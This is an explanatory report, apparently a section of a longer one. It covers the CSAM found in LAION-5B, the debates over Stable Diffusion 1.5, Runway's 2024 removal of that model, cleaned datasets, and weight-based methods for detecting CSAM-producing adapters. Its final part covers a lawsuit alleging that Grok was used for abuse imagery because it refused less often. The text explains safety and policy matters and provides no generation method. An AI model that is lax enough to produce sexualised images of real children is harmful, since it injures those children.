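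Thorn reported a consensus among several leading technology companies and child-safety advocates that platforms should at least temporarily remove models capable of producing CSAM until they have safeguards. That is close to Thiel's position, but Thorn also wanted platforms to remove models trained on CSAM, including 1.5 and its derivatives, and to restore them only after developers had rebuilt them without it. Under this stricter standard, platforms would have to remove even a derivative whose safeguards were good enough for Thiel, because its developers had started from weights partly shaped by abuse images. Thorn argued, largely out of concern for victims, that training on CSAM changes a model's weights, so the images affect everything it produces, including innocent pictures.

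Thorn thought that even if the original developers had cleaned their data and followed every good practice, the effect would have been limited unless the hobbyists who later fine-tuned the model had done the same. Companies told Thorn that they did not know which models to remove and lacked tools for detecting CSAM at scale. Platforms also have a financial reason to keep offering models. Thorn found that hobbyists did not agree on whether generated CSAM is harmful, and some doubted that measures against it work. It concluded that voluntary commitments would not be enough and that legislation would be necessary.

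### Openness and the law

Thiel was less keen on legislation about distribution. He had long worked with open-source software and told Hendrix that he disagreed with colleagues who thought open models should not exist. He could do his study only because the developers of Stable Diffusion had disclosed their training data, though he had expected people to read it as proof that open models were the problem. He suspected that closed models had similar problems to varying degrees, and he wanted their training sets to be open to public audit too.

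Stability AI's *Stable Safety* makes a related case for publishing models, arguing that it lets researchers and authorities "look under the hood". But publishing weights and disclosing data are separate decisions. Thiel searched the LAION-5B dataset, and he could have done so even if Stable Diffusion's weights had never been released. Conversely, he said newer versions of Stable Diffusion were safer in some ways, but complained that their developers had revealed less about how they trained them. Someone can therefore want training data to be auditable, as he does, and still oppose releasing the weights of a model like 1.5.

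A few days after the study appeared, the Democratic representatives Anna Eshoo and Don Beyer proposed the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act. Thiel had not had time to read the bill. He told Hendrix that transparency should be the focus, and "not necessarily" strict legal rules on how people distribute or host models, so his recommendation on 1.5 was an appeal to platforms rather than a call for a ban.

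He also disliked laws that judge a model's risk by its size or by the computing power used to train it, as he thought the EU's legislation did. He attributed this approach partly to worries about artificial general intelligence. He said that a system needs very little computing power to refuse someone a home loan because of their ethnicity, and that people could generate explicit images with Stable Diffusion, and even train it, at home. Stable Diffusion 1.5 supports his argument, since a rule aimed only at the largest models would not cover it.

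Gupta, writing two weeks after the study, wanted much more from the law. He proposed strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, for anyone who releases an unvetted web-scale dataset. He also wanted Congress to criminalize creating, possessing or distributing models trained primarily to produce CSAM. The word "primarily" would exclude Stable Diffusion 1.5 itself, but the ban would cover some of the models that offenders have made from it.

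Richardson asked, in comments to Forbes, "If I've used illegal material to train this model, is the model itself illegal?" Gupta thought it probably was not under existing US law, because weights are not a visual depiction, and he wanted the law changed. Riana Pfefferkorn, Thiel's colleague at Stanford, said on Moderated Content that a law could ban possessing a model trained on real abuse images, provided that it applied only to people who knew about the training data. Otherwise, it could criminalize everyone who had used LAION-5B in good faith. This knowledge requirement would protect people who downloaded Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 2022 better than platforms that were still offering it after December 2023.

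## Runway's removal of the model and what followed (August 2024 to July 2026)

Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face on 29 August 2024, eight months after Thiel's report. The next day it described the removal as a "planned deprecation of research models and code that have not been actively maintained", according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Deprecating a model does not require a company to stop distributing it, as Runway did.

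On the same Friday, LAION released Re-LAION-5B, the cleaned version of its dataset. Thiel praised LAION for significant improvements and said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models" that could still produce CSAM. Runway had just withdrawn the best-known of these, Stable Diffusion 1.5, though it gave a different reason.

### What the cleaned dataset fixed

LAION removed the 2,236 links it had matched to the hash lists. C3P's 14 million hashes produced 1,129 matches, and the Internet Watch Foundation's 2.2 million produced 18. Thiel supplied only 3,114 hashes, but they produced 1,714 matches. The matches total more than 2,236, presumably because the lists overlapped.

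The two charities' lists can account for at most 1,147 of the removed links, so at least 1,089, or nearly half, came from Thiel's list alone. LAION argued that its total refuted claims of "many thousands" of links. But a targeted search had found about a thousand links that were not on two very large lists, so a further search might well have found more. Some of Thiel's hashes may have been false alarms, though.

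In early 2023, LAION had computed its own hashes of the images to stop anyone from inserting false pictures into the dataset. It also removed 399 links that Human Rights Watch had reported for revealing private information about children, although it could confirm this for only some of them.

Re-LAION-5B has two versions. For the first, LAION removed about 65 million entries that had an unsafe score above 0.95 and text matching keywords from child-protection organisations. It chose that threshold because the overwhelming majority of the CSAM matches had scored above 0.99. For the second, it lowered the threshold to 0.45 to remove most sexual images, which brought the total number of entries removed to about 176 million. Researchers have to state their affiliation to get either version, and LAION strongly advises against using them to build products.

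The first version still contains a great many sexual images alongside ordinary pictures of children, so a model trained on it could probably learn to combine the two, as Stable Diffusion 1.5 did. The cleaning also did not affect models already in use.

### Why Runway acted

David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had asked Runway why the model was still publicly available, and ABC News reported that it disappeared days later. *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024), an opinion article in IEEE Spectrum by AI safety experts who had questioned the companies involved, called the removal "one major triumph" that came "seemingly in response to our questions". Runway never answered those questions. Hugging Face's spokesperson, Brigitte Tousignant, told the experts that her company had not taken the model down and suggested asking Runway.

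The timing makes it plausible that the questions at least hastened the removal. Runway had kept the model up for 22 months, then removed it within days of an enquiry about child abuse. Technology companies also had a new reason to worry about liability that week, because French authorities had charged Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging app Telegram, in a case that partly concerned CSAM. Still, Runway said it was retiring code as well as models, which fits a routine clear-out, and nobody has produced direct evidence of its motive. Both explanations could be true, since a company that no longer maintains a model has little reason to defend it.

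Runway attributed the removal to poor maintenance, so other platforms did not have to justify continuing to host the model. If Runway had said that nobody should distribute a model trained on CSAM, every other host would have had to explain why it disagreed.

The platforms had already shown little interest in following Thiel's advice. Before the removal, the IEEE Spectrum writers asked Hugging Face why it hosted the model. Tousignant did not answer directly, but said that the company did not tolerate CSAM, used various safety tools, and encouraged people to use Safe Stable Diffusion, a version that suppresses inappropriate images. That recommendation does little to stop people who want such images, because they can choose the regular version.

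Civitai kept the original and hundreds of derivative models. A spokesperson said the company did not know what data had gone into Stable Diffusion 1.5 and would remove it only if there was evidence of misuse. This was a weak answer by August 2024, because the developers had disclosed their use of LAION's data, Thiel's study had received worldwide press coverage, and the June 2023 paper by Thiel and colleagues had linked most generated CSAM to Stable Diffusion models. Civitai may have wanted evidence about a particular model file, but this would have been very hard to supply because the obvious test is to try to generate CSAM with the model.

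### What the removal changed

In the month before Runway removed the model, people and programs downloaded it from Hugging Face more than six million times, more than any other image generator there, according to a count by Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute reported in IEEE Spectrum. Downloads can exceed the number of people because some programs fetch the model every time they start, but the count shows how much software depended on Runway's page.

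By 7 September 2024, a volunteer had put a copy of the model back on Hugging Face. One commenter had read the licence in 2022 as allowing anyone to redistribute it. In November 2025, Hugging Face showed 2.36 million downloads for that copy. Hugging Face's counts usually cover about a month. If this one did, downloads had fallen by roughly 60 percent since August 2024 but were still very high for a three-year-old model that its developer had abandoned.

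Runway's decision probably explains only part of the fall, because users were also moving to newer models. Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, surveyed 63,288 adapters on a large hosting platform. An adapter, often called a LoRA after the method of making it (low-rank adaptation), is a small file that changes what a larger model produces, and fine-tuning in this way is cheap. The survey by these researchers at the UK AI Security Institute gives the following shares:

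| Base model | Share of adapters |
|---|---|
| FLUX, a newer family of open-weight models | 68.7% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 18.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 4.0% |
| Later versions of Stable Diffusion (2 and 3) | 2.0% |

The survey is poor evidence of what offenders use, because it covers one platform and adapters for every purpose, nearly all of which may be harmless. Offenders may be slower to switch models if an old one does what they want. In a case study that Partnership on AI (2024) published in November, three months after the removal, Thorn said that people were still generating abuse material with Stable Diffusion 1.5. But the survey strengthens the objection that users can turn to other models. In his December 2023 study, Thiel had called 1.5 the most popular model for generating explicit imagery. By 2026, a platform that removed only 1.5 would have affected little of what hobbyists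 were making.

Even so, the volunteer's copy made Hugging Face's role clearer. Hugging Face could refer critics to the developer while Runway's page was up, but keeping the model available after Runway withdrew it was Hugging Face's own choice.

### What the platforms promised

Thorn's Safety by Design principles, which ten companies accepted in April 2024, might have pushed platforms towards removal. According to an IEEE Spectrum article, the commitments include removing models known to be trained on CSAM "or that are capable of producing CSAM", and not hosting them again until someone has rebuilt them without CSAM. The article argued that the law should require this of every company.

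The first half of that rule clearly covers Stable Diffusion 1.5, if some of the CSAM in LAION-5B was used to train it. The second half is much broader, because almost any open-weight image model could produce CSAM after enough fine-tuning. A strict reading would require hosting platforms to remove almost all of these models, while a looser one would need a test of how easily a model can be made to produce CSAM.

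*Safety by Design*, Thorn's first annual progress report, lists eleven companies taking part in the scheme by 2025 (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025). Civitai and Stability AI were among them. Runway, which released Stable Diffusion 1.5, and Hugging Face, the platform that distributed it most widely, were not, so neither had made any promise under the scheme. Civitai had made its promise but still declined to remove the model four months later. Companies could accept the general principles without the more detailed measures that Thorn recommended, which left room for disagreement about what they had agreed to.

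Civitai told Thorn that it develops no models of its own and so has no datasets to clean, and Thorn saw no gap between this and Civitai's commitment to clean its training data. That is reasonable, since separate principles cover hosting. But Thiel had complained about the data behind models like 1.5, and a host can meet this commitment without doing anything about models it hosts but did not train.

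Portnoff and Simpson also relied on what companies chose to tell them. Thorn did not audit the answers, and some companies, including Stability AI, sent links to their existing transparency reports instead of completing the survey. The report is better evidence of what safety measures companies say they take than of how well those measures work.

Some of the developers' answers suggest that they had learned from LAION-5B. Google said that in 2025 it found CSAM while preparing training data and reported it before training any models on the data. Mistral AI said it removed all nudity from its image data. Anthropic was still setting up checks against hash lists, though it had released no models that generate images.

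Meta filters its training data for CSAM unless people have reviewed all of the data or it comes from a platform that appears to scan for CSAM to industry standards. The second exception may be a weakness, especially for old uploads, because Thiel had found that much of the CSAM in LAION-5B came from mainstream sites, many of which do scan.

### Checking models without producing images

To keep its promises, a platform has to know which models are dangerous. Model descriptions help only a little, because uploaders write them. Africa and colleagues found detailed training records for just 21 percent of the adapters in their survey. Moderators usually test a model by prompting it and looking at the results, but in the United States generating CSAM is illegal for any purpose, including a safety test.

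In July 2026, researchers from MIT and Thorn, led by MIT graduate student Vinith Suriyakumar, presented a way to test adapters without generating images. They feed random data into the altered model, measure how its internal layers respond, and stop before it produces an image. WebWire's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, a press release, says the team tested the method on variations of three types of model, using adapters already known to produce CSAM, other harmful images or safe content. It reports that the method identified the adapters specialised for CSAM with 100 percent accuracy.

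A perfect score on known examples is impressive, but a platform would also need to know how often the method flags harmless files in ordinary use. If people uploaded 10,000 harmless adapters in a month and the method flagged one percent of them, moderators would have 100 false alarms to resolve, and they could not do so by generating images.

Africa and colleagues used simple classifiers to examine an adapter's weights for traces of what it had learned, which avoided running the model. Because they could not lawfully study adapters trained on illegal images, they trained 957 harmless ones for Stable Diffusion 1.5, each on one subject, such as birds, landscapes or faces of a certain age. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, their method scored 0.976 at telling seven categories of subject apart, and 0.993 at telling whether the faces an adapter had learned were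 those of children, youths or adults. On the seven categories, it did about as well as the MIT team's approach with less computation. Results on two newer models were similar.

Platforms need to detect adapters that produce sexual images of children, and age is only a proxy for that. An adapter that draws children may belong to someone illustrating a picture book, so a real screening system would also have to recognise sexual content, and the combination may be harder to detect than either alone. The MIT and Thorn work is stronger on this point because it used adapters that produce CSAM.

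Both methods could help with one of the main difficulties in Thiel's recommendation, that nobody could examine thousands of derivatives by hand. They are less useful for deciding what to do about Stable Diffusion 1.5 itself, because they are meant to find what an adapter has added to a model, and the worry about 1.5 is what it could do before anyone altered it.

### The lawsuit against SpaceXAI and Stability AI

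Victims have also begun to sue developers. In March 2026 three teenagers from Tennessee sued Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, over sexual images that someone had made from real photographs of them. On 14 July they amended the complaint to add two more plaintiffs and name Stability AI as a defendant, according to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026). The claims against Stability AI come from the three original plaintiffs, who allege that an app on the perpetrator's phone "relied on Stability AI's image-producing tools".

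CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands* reports that the complaint accuses Stability AI of releasing Stable Diffusion 1.0 despite knowing that its training data included CSAM. The complaint also alleges that the company strengthened its safeguards in version 2.0, then weakened them when users complained. The suit is not about Runway's release of version 1.5. The plaintiffs' law firm, Lieff Cabraser, says they are suing under state law and federal laws on child abuse imagery and trafficking, on behalf of anyone in the United States whose childhood photographs people used in this way through Grok or apps built on Stability AI's models.

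The allegation that Stability AI knew about the CSAM in 2022 looks difficult to prove from the public record. People had warned about LAION's data, but Thiel made the first known count a year later, and Stability AI has declined to say what it knew. The plaintiffs' claim that misuse was foreseeable is stronger. Emad Mostaque, then the company's chief executive, had defended the filtering in version 2.0 by citing the danger of combining sexual content with images of children. If the company later relaxed that filtering, it would struggle to argue that the risk was unforeseen.

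Michigan Public cites research by a group including scholars from the University of Wisconsin-Madison and MIT, which found that version 2 was much less popular than the models before and after it, and that people generated a higher proportion of explicit content with a more recent model. These findings fit the claim that safeguards drove users away from Stability AI, but do not establish why the company changed them. Stability AI replied that any suggestion that safety was not a top priority was "categorically wrong" and that it had "implemented robust safeguards".

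The plaintiffs may also have to show which model the app used. If it was 1.5 or a derivative, Stability AI could repeat its 2023 statement to Forbes that another company had released 1.5. The plaintiffs could answer that Stability AI had paid for the computing power. A court would then have to divide responsibility for an open-weight model among the organisations that made it. Hugging Face avoided doing this when Runway and Stability AI fell out in 2022.

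The allegations about Grok, SpaceXAI's chatbot, suggest that keeping a model closed does not always prevent abuse. According to the complaint, one plaintiff's stepfather used Grok to make about 7,000 sexual images and videos from a single photograph of her as a child, and chose it because it refused less often than other AI models. Grok runs on the company's servers, so the company could have blocked the requests. The complaint alleges that the company sent NCMEC, the US clearing house for abuse reports, only one report about her, without the generated images, and did not give investigators the man's IP address when they asked. If this is right, the safeguards possible in a closed service did very little to protect her. Police could at least ask the company for information, which they could not have done if he had used an open-weight model at home.

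### Recent figures on generated abuse material

NCMEC received more than 1.5 million reports of AI-generated CSAM in 2025, up from 67,000 in 2024, according to WebWire. But the number of reports is not a count of images or offenders, and it rises when companies search more thoroughly. Some reports may concern real CSAM that developers found in their training data, since companies such as Google report those findings to NCMEC.

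The Internet Watch Foundation has counted images directly, though on a much smaller scale. For a study published in October 2023, its trained analysts looked at each of more than 11,000 AI-generated images that users had posted to one dark-web forum in a month, and judged nearly 3,000 to be criminal, according to IEEE Spectrum. Because the study covered only one forum, it doesn't show how much such material exists overall.

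Neither figure can be attributed to Stable Diffusion 1.5 or to any other single model. An image often contains no reliable sign of which model made it, and by 2025 people could make sexualised images of real children with mainstream closed services as well as open-weight models. Reports rose steeply after August 2024, but neither a rise nor a fall could show whether Runway's removal of the model had worked.
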